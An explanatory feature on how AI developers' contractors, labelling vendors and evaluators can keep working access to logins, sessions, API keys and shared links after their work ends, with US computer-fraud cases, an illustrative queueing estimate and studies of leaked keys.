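# Contractors and data-labelling vendors as a source of AI security incidents after their access should have ended

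## Who the contractors are and what they are given

Companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pay outside firms, and through them a very large number of freelancers, to write example answers, rate chatbot replies, test models before release and provide ordinary technical services. These workers need a login and instructions, usually some data, and in some jobs access to the unreleased model. Much of the work lasts only days or weeks, and access does not always end when the work does. Outsiders who can still get in afterwards, or who still hold material, are a different security problem from those who misuse access during the job, because by then there may be no one watching them.

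The developer is the company that trains the model. A vendor is an outside firm that the developer hires, and a worker is a person who does the vendor's work, often as a freelancer rather than an employee. "Contractor" refers to either a vendor or a worker where the difference does not matter. Data labelling means writing, rating or correcting the examples that developers use to train or test a model.

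### Why developers pay outsiders

A model can learn to program largely by trial and error because a computer can check whether code runs, but no such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Developers have therefore paid billions of dollars to have professionals write down, in detail, what counts as good work in their fields, according to *You Could Be Next*, a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine that appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Other workers judge what a chatbot produces. Training on these judgements is called reinforcement learning with human feedback, and companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use it, according to the AI Now Institute.

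Outside testing is also useful because a developer has an interest in the results of its own tests and may not employ specialists such as virologists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, credits external assessors with independence and specialist knowledge that internal teams can lack, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their work as a protection against blind spots and self-confirmation.

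### One task, from developer to worker and back

In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The project is a useful example because leaked documents show most of the chain between OpenAI and the contractors.

International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* describes how contractors called "prompt reviewers" are given ChatGPT users' conversations. The conversations come from consumer plans, where the setting that lets OpenAI use chats to improve its models is on by default. OpenAI first filters out names, addresses, emails and phone numbers, though it concedes that some identifying details get through. Reviewers also receive a summary of the user's earlier dealings with ChatGPT, which can include a location. They write a short account of what the user wanted, criticise several versions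 of the chatbot's reply and score them from one to seven. A firm called Crossing Hurdles recruits some of the reviewers, and Mercor, a vendor that supplies experts to AI developers, handles their pay.

On OpenAI's projects, another layer of contractors checks the work of the first, partly to catch people who have had an AI write their answers. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes the checkers' instructions. The developer then uses the scores to train the model. In the usual form of reinforcement learning with human feedback, it trains a second model to predict what score a person would give, then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies earn higher predicted scores. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI as saying that the training data for two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, included material from "human trainers".

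A worker at the far end of such a chain may not know which developer the work is for. "Katya", the pseudonymous Mercor worker whose story opens the Verge and New York Magazine feature, heard her managers refer only to "the client". The developer may also not know who the workers are. It decides when a project stops, but the vendor is often better placed to know which individuals were on it.

Labour supply chains also differ in who runs the labelling software. Sama, an outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi, employed its workers directly, and they labelled data inside Meta's own software. "There was only time tracking from our end," one of them told Arends (2026) for *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*. In that arrangement, the developer presumably controls the labelling accounts. When the vendor runs the platform, the developer has to rely on the vendor to close them.

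### What each kind of contractor receives

Most of these contractors work for labelling and expert-recruitment vendors. Scale AI, for years the best known of these vendors, started with large crews who labelled text and images, and later added better-paid contractors with doctorates or nursing degrees (Fortune, 2025). Google uses GlobalLogic and Accenture, among others, for rating work. Workers typically get an account on a labelling platform, access to a channel on Slack (a workplace chat service), a project guide and batches of data. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* mentions instruction guides, Slack channels and real conversations among the Project Lily materials that reached reporters.

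The guide can be as sensitive as the data because it shows what a developer is trying to change in its model. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits what personal information contractors see, but that those on personalisation projects may view some of it.

Evaluation partners are vendors that test a model's abilities or safety, often before release. They include METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular. In July 2026, Irregular's supposedly sealed test environment turned out to be connected to the public internet, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave its partners early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved before its release. Those who tested for cyber and biological dangers could use versions with the safety measures removed. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

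This access is sensitive but usually limited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which a tester sends prompts and reads the replies, from white-box access, in which the tester can also examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. They reach the model through an API, a channel that lets one program use another, while the model stays on the developer's machines. After a typical evaluation, a tester might therefore still have a working connection and a file of recorded replies. It would be unusual for them to have a copy of the model weights, the learned numbers needed to run the model independently. Access can also be brief. Apollo and the UK's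 AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Penetration testers are a related group. They attack a company's systems with its permission to find security flaws before criminals do, so they finish the job knowing where the flaws are. Sometimes a contractor hires them, because OpenAI requires the firms that provide it with professional services to hire outside penetration testers for their own networks.

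That obligation comes from OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, terms from June 2026 for staffing and service firms. The terms cover people from these firms who work for OpenAI or, on its behalf, for its customers, and who are expected to handle systems, models, configurations and credentials belonging to either. This is probably the broadest access, though it goes to far fewer people. At least 15 days before the work starts, the firm must give OpenAI a staffing plan that names everyone with access, and it must correct the plan within 24 hours of any change.

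### How many people, and how quickly they leave

Scale AI has a workforce of 240,000 or more, according to Business Insider, which reported in June 2025 that the firm had left client documents open to anyone with the link. An internal document obtained by Cox says that OpenAI-related projects can include over ten thousand contractors. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025. SOMO, a Dutch research centre cited by Arends, found almost 500 companies active in AI data collection and labelling. It also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. These figures measure different things, and none counts live accounts, which is the number a security team would want.

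Contractors come and go unusually quickly compared with ordinary employees. Katya had been working for two days when her project paused, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone in the Slack channel that it was cancelled. Within days Mercor offered her another project, with an onboarding call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Futurism also reports that Mercor contracts often end without warning.

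Whole projects have ended this way:

- In August 2025 more than 200 people who rated Google's AI products lost their work. GlobalLogic, the vendor, gave them no notice, according to Deccan Herald. In September xAI cut over 500 people, about a third of its data annotation team, as Tom's Hardware reported, though that was a developer shrinking a team of its own.
- On 11 November 2025 Mercor told workers on a project with the code name Musen that it was over because of "project scope changes". More than 5,000 people had worked on it at its peak, two of them told Business Insider. Soon afterwards Mercor offered them places on a similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21, as Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, recounts.
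- On 16 April 2026 Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi after Meta terminated its contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026).

These reports are about lost income, and none describes a worker who got back into a system. They are indirectly relevant to security because when thousands of people leave a project on one day, someone has to find and revoke thousands of permissions, quite possibly with no more warning than the workers had.

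The Sama case also shows that it can be hard to say when a contractor's work ended. "Grace", a pseudonymous worker there, told Arends that Meta emptied the task queues around midnight on the day in February when a Swedish newspaper exposed what Meta's smart glasses recorded. She was still checking in for night shifts in April. Sama began winding down and selling off its assets in November, according to Perrigo (2026) in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Once a vendor has closed, a developer may have nobody left to confirm what the vendor deleted.

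A developer can also stop using a vendor that is still in business. By June 2025 OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49 per cent stake, and relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor.

Many contractors serve several developers. The customers of Mercor, which confirmed a data breach in April 2026, have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). One worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform told Nieman Lab that she reviews anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms for professional services forbid named staff to do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's written approval. Its more general *Supplier Security Measures* have no such clause.

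This overlap complicates the end of a project. A vendor that expects to offer a worker another project next week has a good reason to keep her account open. It has to remove only her permission to see the old project, which takes more precision than deleting the account of someone who has left.

### A worker's logins, and the day after

Suppose a worker, Ruth, rates chatbot replies from home for a labelling vendor. She is invented, but her circumstances are much like Katya's.

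When Ruth joins, the vendor creates an account for her on its labelling platform. The account records who she is and what she may open. To use it she needs a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of the right to enter, such as her password. Once she logs in, the platform opens a session so that she doesn't have to enter the password again at every click. Her browser keeps a session token, a string of characters that the platform accepts in place of the password until the token expires or an administrator cancels it. Anyone who copies the token can use the session as if they were Ruth.

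Ruth's vendor uses single sign-on, so she logs in to one identity service to reach the labelling platform, the Slack channel and the document store. OpenAI requires its suppliers to use single sign-on for all interactive logins to the systems involved in its work. When somebody leaves, an administrator can disable one central login instead of a separate login for each tool. That blocks new logins, but a session already open in one of the tools may continue until its token expires. If Ruth once used her private email address to open the project guide through a shared link, disabling her central login does not affect that link.

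Some weeks in, her team has to compare a few thousand replies, and a supervisor sends everyone an API key, a string that lets software use a model, often without identifying a person. Ruth pastes it into a small script, and five colleagues do the same. The developer's records show that the key was used but not who used it, and nobody can switch it off for Ruth without cutting off the other five.

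Least privilege is the principle that people should have access only to what their task requires, and OpenAI requires its suppliers to follow it. Ruth can therefore open her own batch of conversations but not the others. This limits how much she could see or take, but not how long she keeps her access.

One Friday a supervisor writes in the channel that the client has cancelled the project. On Saturday, Ruth's browser may still have an open session, and the key in her script may still let her query the model. Her laptop may hold a folder of conversations she saved to work on during a train journey. She remembers much of the guide, including what the client disliked about its own chatbot. The developer already has her ratings, whether careful or careless, and closing her account doesn't change them.

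## What it means for access to end

Whether Ruth's access should have ended that Friday depends on what had ended by then. Contract work like hers can end in at least five ways, and these can happen on different days.

A task ends when the worker hands it in. Once Ruth has compared a batch of replies, she has no reason to reopen those conversations, although the next batch may already be in her queue. A project ends when the developer has enough data or stops wanting it. A worker's place on a project can end before the project does, because she resigns or because a checker decides that an AI wrote her answers. The vendor's contract with the developer may cover many projects in succession, or end while several are still running. An evaluation partner's trial of an unreleased model can end in less than a week, even if the partner expects to test the next one.

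The permissions that should be removed depend on what has ended. When a task ends, the worker should lose access to that task's batch of data. When a project ends, everyone on it should lose access to the guide, the Slack channel and the rest of the data. When a vendor's contract ends, its supervisors and engineers should also lose their accounts, even if they never labelled anything. When a trial ends, a tester should lose access to the early checkpoints and the versions without safety measures, but may keep using the released model as any customer can.

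These dates can be far apart. At Sama, tasks stopped in February 2026 and redundancy notices came in April, so an administrator could have justified closing a worker's account in either month.

### Permission, ability and possession

None of these endings makes a password stop working; someone has to disable it separately. It therefore helps to distinguish permission, ability and possession. A person has permission if she is allowed to enter a system, ability if she holds a credential that the system still accepts, and possession if she already has a copy of what was inside and doesn't need to enter again.

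A person's access to a system has ended when they can no longer get in with anything they hold, whether a password, an open session, an API key or a shared link. It should end when their permission does. Revocation is the technical act that makes a credential or permission setting stop working, and the revocation delay is the time between the end of permission and that act. A person who can still get in during the delay has retained access. OpenAI's terms for suppliers set deadlines for revocation.

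Revocation only removes a contractor's ability to use the vendor's systems. If the vendor disables Ruth's login on Saturday morning, the folder of conversations on her laptop is still there. It is now a retained copy, and the vendor may have no way to check whether she deletes it.

An expired login does not prove that permission has ended. Authorised people often let their passwords lapse before renewing them, according to a footnote in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Nosal* (2016). People can also have access without permission. Anyone who had the link to one of Scale AI's open documents could read it, whether or not they were permitted to.

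Judges have also had to distinguish permission from ability. They usually call these "authorization" and "access", and often use "revoke" for ending either one. In *United States v. Eddings* (2025), the Third Circuit majority wrote that access is "neither necessary nor sufficient for authorization". An employer can withdraw permission by email at midnight, but the account may keep working until someone is at work to disable it.

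### When nobody closed the account

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US federal law from the 1980s, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally entering a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has. It applies to practically every computer connected to the internet. Penalties range from fines to ten years in prison, and victims can also sue. None of the cases below involved an AI developer, but they are useful because they tested how the law applies when a person's work has ended and her login, or somebody else's, still works.

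Robert Steele was an executive and backup systems administrator at an IT firm that worked for US defence agencies. After SRA International bought the firm, he resigned and joined a competitor. He kept logging in to SRA's server through a "backdoor" account from his old job, and downloaded documents about contracts his new employer was competing for. The Justice Department says he logged in more than 79,000 times (about 300 times a day) between 15 December 2010 and 2 September 2011, when FBI agents seized his equipment.

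Steele argued that SRA had never changed the password, so his conduct might have been "ethically dubious" but was not unauthorised. The argument has some merit, because a company controls its own passwords and can shut an account in minutes, while an outsider can't see what it meant to do. If a working password doesn't show that its holder is authorised, someone could be convicted of a crime for going against wishes the company never expressed.

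In *United States v. Steele* (2014), the Fourth Circuit rejected, on the facts, the argument that a working password meant Steele still had permission to use his former employer's system. The employer, SRA, had taken back his laptop, barred him from its offices and closed his main account, and he had promised in his resignation letter not to enter the system again. The court reasoned that SRA had overlooked one password, not that it wanted him to keep using it, and upheld his conviction and 48-month sentence. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and the facts were unusually bad for Steele because few departing workers put such a promise in writing.

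### A borrowed login

In the Nosal case, the executive search firm Korn/Ferry had closed the accounts. David Nosal, a regional director there, was secretly setting up a rival firm. When he announced that he was leaving, Korn/Ferry kept him on for a year as a contractor to finish some open searches, but revoked his login on 8 December 2004, well before his work ended. He could still ask employees for research help on those searches. Becky Christian and Mark Jacobson, two colleagues who joined his new business, also lost their logins when they left.

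Christian and Jacobson lacked access to Searcher, Korn/Ferry's database of more than a million executives. Three times in 2005, one of them logged in as Nosal's former assistant, who had stayed at the company at his request. On one of those occasions, Jacobson downloaded information on 2,400 executives.

The Ninth Circuit upheld Nosal's conviction. Korn/Ferry had withdrawn permission from Nosal and two other former employees, and the assistant could not restore it by sharing her password. Nosal also argued that as a contractor he was entitled to information from the database. The court replied that a right to receive information is different from permission to enter the system that holds it, and that in any case his right covered only his open searches.

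Judge Reinhardt dissented because he thought the ruling threatened to criminalise ordinary password sharing. He pointed out that the assistant could lawfully use Searcher, and that it would have been no crime for the others to tell her step by step what to look up. The majority answered that if an employee could authorise outsiders by handing over her password, she could let in anyone, including a competitor or a thief. It also relied on the statute's requirement of intent to defraud, which it thought would protect a person who asks a spouse to print a boarding pass.

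A labelling worker who loses her place on a project and then logs in with the account of a friend who is still on it would be in much the same position as Christian. The vendor would have promptly revoked her own account, and its records would show only the friend working.

Nosal's group had also copied material from Searcher before they left, using their own passwords. In an earlier 2012 ruling in the same case, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the five charges that rested on those downloads. The employees had broken company rules on how they could use the data, but they had been allowed into the database. This statute therefore did not cover the copies they took while they still had permission.

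### What Van Buren changed

The Supreme Court considered that difference between entry and misuse in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), when it reversed the conviction of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. He had searched a licence-plate database in return for about $5,000, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He used his own valid login and knew that the department forbade personal searches.

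Much of the argument was about the word "so". Under the statute, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information that he is "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to cover any limit on the circumstances, such as a rule against personal use. The majority took it to refer only to the method the statute had already mentioned, using a computer one is authorised to access. On that reading, a worker commits no offence under this clause if she opens a folder she has access to for a bad reason, but she does if she gets into a folder that is closed to her. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" test, and added that the government's reading would make a criminal of anyone who read the news on a work computer against company policy.

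Before this, some courts had held that an employee lost her authorisation as soon as she turned against her employer. The Supreme Court's reading leaves little room for that view. If Ruth copies her own batch of conversations during the project in order to sell them, she breaks her contract and perhaps other laws, but probably not this one. If she logs in and copies the same batch for the same purpose a week after the project ends, she may well break this law. Her liability under it therefore depends largely on when her permission ended.

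The Supreme Court majority in *Van Buren* declined to decide whether only technical barriers determine if access is authorized or whether contracts and policies count too, according to a footnote quoted in *Do We Even Need the Computer Fraud & Abuse Act (CFAA)?* on Eric Goldman's blog. Steele's argument would be much stronger if only technical barriers counted. Lower courts have been cautious since. In August 2025, the Third Circuit held that employees with legitimate access did not violate the CFAA by breaking workplace computer policies when there was no evidence of "code-based hacking", according to Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025).

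### A resignation that did not end permission

Four months later the same court dealt with somebody whose work had ended. In August 2014 Jude Denis began helping the Prostate Cancer Foundation with a fundraiser. The foundation, which regarded her as a temporary contractor, put a link on her own computer that opened a board member's email account without showing her the password. She quit after a week, on 21 August, and asked for payment, but the foundation stopped answering her. From 22 September she used the link to read emails and download internal documents, which she sent to a friend, Frances Eddings. Eddings then threatened to release thousands of them unless the foundation paid $150,000 plus a 25 per cent fee for herself. The foundation disabled the link on 1 October.

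A jury convicted both women. In December 2025 the Third Circuit overturned Eddings's conviction by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that only the employer can withdraw permission it gave, and that a resignation is the worker's act. No contract tied Denis's permission to her job, and the foundation had taken no step to withdraw it before 1 October.

Eddings went further and argued that permission lasts until the employer locks the person out, which is the purest form of the open-account argument. All three judges rejected this argument. The majority noted that the statute separately bans trafficking in passwords, which would make little sense if a working password amounted to permission. An email telling the worker that she may no longer enter might be enough to end permission. The majority also read Steele's case as consistent with its rule, because SRA had taken several steps to shut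 him out even though it missed one account.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves, in dissent, would have let a jury decide whether permission had lapsed without any such step. One of her examples is an IT contractor who receives a celebrity's password for a single job, finishes it, and logs back in eight weeks later to steal something embarrassing. She thought a jury could find that his permission ended with the job. A labelling worker who has handed in her last task is in a similar position. The majority's rule seems to fit her case poorly, because it would require someone to have told her, or a contract or perhaps a policy to have stated, that her permission ended with the work.

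The ruling binds only the federal courts in that court's region, and the majority left open whether firing someone is enough by itself. An earlier Sixth Circuit case, *United States v. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed* (2015), suggests that it is. GlobalSource IT, an outsourcing firm, fired Shahulhameed, a contractor for Toyota, on the evening of 23 August 2012. A few hours later, an attack from his account disabled several of Toyota's servers. His manager had emailed him around midnight to confirm that he was fired, and Toyota closed the account on the next business day. Shahulhameed argued that he had permission until the account was closed. The Sixth Circuit held that a reasonable jury could find otherwise.

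This case is the closest to AI contract work, because the vendor ended the job and the client controlled the account. A developer in that position would do well to state in the contract which of the five endings withdraws a worker's permission, and to make sure the vendor tells the worker when it happens. A Slack message that the client has cancelled the project may be enough to withdraw that permission, but it doesn't mention access.

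A company that leaves an account open is still at fault when an intruder misuses it. *Failure to terminate access can be costly* (Dissent, 2024) reports that US health regulators imposed a $1.19 million penalty on a healthcare organisation after a former contractor entered its patient records three times. The failings they listed included having no procedures for ending the access of people who had left.

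### How many accounts stay open

The number of such accounts at any moment depends on how many people leave and how long revocation takes. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, connects the two. It holds that the average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. Here the system is the set of accounts that still work although their owners have lost permission. Each departure adds an account to the set and each revocation takes one out, so:

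live accounts of departed workers = departures per day × average revocation delay in days

If a vendor has 10,000 workers and replaces the 20 per cent who leave each month, about 67 people leave each day. If the vendor misses one of their accounts and finds it only at a quarterly review, that account stays open for an average of about 45 days after the worker leaves.

| Revocation delay (assumed) | Live accounts of departed workers |
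|---|---|
| One day for everyone | about 67 |
| One week for everyone | about 470 |
| 30 days for everyone | about 2,000 |
| One day for 95 per cent, 45 days for the 5 per cent missed | about 213 |

Missed accounts make up about 150 of the 213 in the last row. A vendor that already revokes most accounts within a day would therefore gain little by revoking them within an hour. Holding the review every month would cut the average wait for a missed account to 15 days and remove about 100 of the 150.

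All of these inputs are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. The model describes an average over a long period, but labelling projects often end all at once. If a project the size of Mercor's Musen at its peak closed in one day, it would add about 5,000 accounts to the total. The model also counts only one account per worker, although Ruth had several ways to get access. It leaves out workers who move to another project, even though the vendor still has to remove their old permissions.

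The formula also needs the date permission ended, which can be hard to determine. Denis stopped work 41 days before the foundation disabled her link. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, she had permission until the link was disabled, so the revocation delay was zero. A vendor that measured this way could report very short delays while hundreds of former workers could still log in. For security purposes, it makes more sense to measure the delay from when the person's reason for access ends.

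The count also doesn't measure harm. Shahulhameed needed only a few hours to cause it. At the other extreme, Dissent describes a breach at a retailer that came to light in May 2024, in which intruders took information on about 20 million customers. They used a former contractor's forgotten account, whose login somebody had probably stolen around 2021. It is unclear when the contractor left.

The number of former workers who still hold copied files depends on how quickly the copies are deleted, just as the number who still have working accounts depends on how quickly access is revoked. If every departing worker in the example kept a file and nobody ever deleted one, the number of people holding files would keep growing by 2,000 a month, however quickly the vendor closed their accounts.

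## Accounts, keys and shared links that still work

On the Saturday after her project ended, Ruth still had a named account, an open browser session, a copy of her team's API key and a link to the project guide. Someone has to revoke each of these separately, and the vendor may have a record of only the account.

### The account nobody closed

A named account often stays open because one company didn't tell another that a worker had left. Suppose the developer runs the labelling platform, as Meta did for Sama's workers. A supervisor at the vendor takes a worker off the project and updates the vendor's staffing list. Someone then has to tell the developer, so that an administrator there can disable the worker's account. If nobody does, the developer has little evidence that the worker has left, because the idle account looks much like that of someone on holiday.

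Companies can connect the vendor's staffing system to the developer's identity service, so that marking Ruth as gone disables her login within minutes without anyone having to send a message. A supervisor still has to mark her as gone, and may not do so if the vendor hopes to offer her another project next week. The connection also misses any account created by hand outside the identity service.

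A cruder control is to have every account expire at the end of the month unless a supervisor renews it. If the supervisor forgets, the account closes, which is safer than leaving it open but locks out anyone still working. A supervisor with 400 renewals to do on the last afternoon may well approve them all without checking.

A case from outside the AI industry illustrates how quickly someone can use an account that an employer has failed to close. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers, worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stored data for some of them. When the company discovered that Sohaib had a felony conviction, it dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*.

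The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that the company then cut Sohaib's connection to its network and disabled his Windows account at about 4:50 p.m. Five minutes later he allegedly tried to get in and failed, while Muneeb got in and told his brother that he was still connected. According to the indictment, Muneeb blocked other users from a government database at 4:56 and deleted it. By 5:52 he had allegedly deleted about 96 databases and twice asked an AI tool how to clear the logs. Half an hour later, he allegedly began copying 1,805 files from his company laptop to a USB drive.

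According to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, and the court has listed his sentencing for 16 December. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that he has since tried to withdraw the plea. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy, password trafficking and a firearms offence.

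The company evidently knew how to cut off access, because it cut off Sohaib's at about the moment it fired him. Sims says it forgot about Muneeb. One account left open for about an hour would barely change a count of open accounts like the one in the Little's law example, but this lapse was serious because the account could delete databases. When people have that kind of access, an employer should disable it before the dismissal meeting starts and check the list of names twice. Ruth could do much less harm with her one batch of conversations. The closer parallel in AI work is a vendor's engineer, or a contractor from a professional services firm, who holds credentials for a developer's own systems.

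Revoking Muneeb's access promptly would not have disabled every login he allegedly held. The indictment also alleges that he moved about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network to his own devices. They belonged to members of the public who used a government complaints portal. He allegedly tried them on other websites, got into hundreds of email accounts and was still using them in December 2025, more than nine months after he lost his job. His employer could disable his account and reset the portal's passwords, but it could not reset the same passwords where people had reused them, such as on hotel or airline accounts.

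A forgotten account can also be useful to someone who never worked for the company, as in the 2024 retailer breach. Malware that collects saved passwords had probably taken the former contractor's login, and criminal marketplaces were offering it as early as May 2021, according to the court filing that Dissent quotes. Dissent asks why the login still worked three years later and whether the retailer required a second factor, such as a code from a phone. A second factor would probably have made the stolen password useless by itself. Disabling any account after, say, 45 days without a login might also have helped, although it would not stop a thief who logs in every month.

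### Sessions that outlast the password

An administrator might change Ruth's password to end her access. This may not affect the browser tab she left open, because the tab has relied on a session token rather than her password since she logged in.

Whether a new password also cancels an old token depends on the platform's design. Some platforms check every request against a list of open sessions, so an administrator can end a contractor's session by removing it from the list. Others issue a signed token with an expiry time and check only the signature and the time. This is faster, but nobody can cancel a token early unless the engineers have added a way to do so.

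Engineers usually deal with this by making signed tokens short-lived. Suppose Ruth's lasts an hour. Her browser also holds a refresh token, which might last 30 days, and exchanges it for a new one-hour token so that she doesn't have to log in every hour. If the administrator cancels the refresh token at noon, she loses access by one o'clock. If he changes only the password, and the platform doesn't cancel the refresh token when the password changes, she could keep her access until the refresh token expires.

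Apps that Ruth connected to her account may have their own tokens, so a note-taking app she once allowed to read the project's Slack channel may keep reading it after her browser has lost access. Many services have a command that ends every session and disconnects every app at once, and an administrator should run it as well as disabling the account. The command doesn't affect tools outside that service. Even with single sign-on, each tool has to be able to receive the instruction to end a session, and some can't.

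The Akhters' employer took both necessary steps with Sohaib. It cut his network connection, which would have ended any open session, and disabled his Windows account, which stopped him from logging in again. The indictment doesn't specify whether Muneeb used an open session or a new login. If nobody had disabled his account, either would have worked.

### Shared and rented accounts

Sometimes a whole team shares one login. For instance, a developer may give a vendor a single account on a testing tool, and a supervisor passes the password to six people. When one of them leaves, the vendor has to change the password and tell the other five. With a fifth of workers leaving each month, a team of six would need a new password about once a month, and a team of 50 would need one every few days. A busy supervisor might well put this off. The logs are also little help in spotting a former worker who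 still logs in, because they show only the team's account.

The best control is to give each person their own account. If the tool doesn't allow that, a password manager can fill in the password without showing it, so that a worker can't write it down or pass it on. Someone still has to remove the worker's access when they leave. Jude Denis's link to the board member's email hid the password in a similar way, and it still worked a month after she quit.

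A worker whom a vendor has removed can also return through someone else's account. He pays a person who has passed the vendor's identity check for her login, either outright or with a share of the earnings. His work then appears to the vendor to be hers, so he can keep working even though the vendor has fully closed his own account. Nosal's colleagues got back into Korn/Ferry's database in much the same way, using the login of an assistant who still worked there.

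To catch someone using another worker's account, a vendor can ask for a live photograph at login and compare it with the worker's identity document. It can also look for devices or bank accounts that several workers share. The account's owner can defeat the photograph check by taking the photograph and then handing over the open session. The search for shared devices can also flag honest workers who live together and use the same laptop.

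Vendors remove workers for misconduct. Ticong (2025) reports in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that Scale AI kept spreadsheets marking some of its contractors as "cheating" and other files naming people it had "mistakenly banned". Ticong doesn't report that any of them came back through another person's account, though a worker who lost his income through a mistaken ban would have an obvious motive to try.

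### API keys that belong to nobody

The API key in Ruth's script is harder to revoke than her login because five colleagues use the same key. Disabling her login doesn't stop the script, which may keep working for years because many keys have no expiry date.

To shut out a former contractor who has a shared key, the team has to rotate it by creating a new key, putting that into every program that needs it and then switching off the old one. Any program the team forgets will stop working. The problem is much smaller if each worker has her own key with an expiry date and a spending limit, because an administrator can then switch off one key without affecting anyone else. But if a colleague lends her another key, for example when hers fails close to a deadline, switching off her own key no longer shuts her out.

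There are no public figures for how long departed contractors' keys keep working, but researchers have measured how long keys work after someone accidentally publishes them, which is a similar question. In *Keys on Doormats*, the newest of these studies, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the front pages of about 10 million websites, as a public archive had recorded them in September 2025, for strings that looked like keys to 14 services. They tested the candidates with harmless requests and found 1,748 that worked, including 181 for OpenAI's services. Older recordings of the same sites showed that these keys had been public for 12 months on average, and for up to five years.

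The 12-month average is too high as an estimate for all exposed keys. The researchers could trace only keys that still worked in September 2025, so a key that its owner had revoked after a week had little chance of entering the sample. But the keys in the sample were still working when the measurement stopped, so their full lifetimes will average more than 12 months.

Demir and colleagues then emailed the owners. Within 14 days, the number of keys visible on the websites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only about a quarter, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had deleted the key from the page but left it active, so anyone who had copied it or found an archived version of the page could still use it. After almost six months, 660 keys still worked. Similarly, a supervisor who deletes an old Slack message containing an API key, but doesn't revoke the key,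 leaves it usable by anyone who copied it.

Some owners may also have been wrong about what their keys could open. One firmware developer told the researchers that his exposed key could only read public code, but when he checked, he found that it had full access and revoked it. The 119 working keys for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, opened 9,720 collections of code in total, and one key accounted for 3,496 of them. A vendor should check what a departed worker's key can open before deciding that it is too minor to revoke.

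GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, followed keys and other credentials over a longer period for *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). The company retested those it had confirmed as valid when they appeared in public code on GitHub.

| Year the credential leaked | Share still valid at the latest test |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 per cent |
| 2023 | 66 per cent |
| 2024 | 70 per cent |
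| 2025 | 77 per cent |

Owners had revoked 23 per cent of the credentials that leaked in 2025. Of those that leaked in 2022, 64 per cent were still valid after four years, compared with the 35 per cent or so that would have been if owners had revoked 23 per cent of the remainder every year. So most owners who revoke a leaked credential do so early, and one that is still valid after a year will probably still be valid a year later. According to GitGuardian, nearly 70 per cent of the 2022 group were still valid in January 2025, so owners revoked only about one in twelve of those over the next year.

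GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear of breaking a working product when they change a key. The firm has a commercial interest in the problem looking large, but Demir and colleagues also found that three quarters of the working keys remained active two weeks after they sent specific warnings. Neither group of keys came from contractors, and a vendor that ends a project has the advantage of knowing that it has ended. Even so, keys are unlikely to be revoked more often when nobody has warned the owner. About 28 per cent of the incidents GitGuardian studied began in collaboration and productivity tools, the sort of place where Ruth's supervisor posted the team's key.

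An AI developer can be just as slow to disable a leaked key. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that GitGuardian warned an xAI employee on 2 March 2025 that he had published a key on GitHub, and that the key still worked on 30 April. It gave access to unreleased versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and to private models, including one apparently trained on data from SpaceX. When GitGuardian told xAI's security team directly, the team referred it to a programme for outside bug reports, and the page with the key disappeared within hours. That July, a government employee, Marko Elez, published another key, which gave access to more than four dozen xAI models, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Neither leak was a case of a contractor's access surviving the end of a job, though people sometimes mention them alongside contractor incidents. They do show that a single key can give access to unreleased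 models, and that warning the person who leaked it may not be enough to get it disabled.

### The Scale AI documents

A shared link has much the same weakness as a shared key. When a supervisor sets a Google Doc so that anyone with the link can open it, Google doesn't ask readers to log in, so a contractor who has the link can still open the document after their account is closed.

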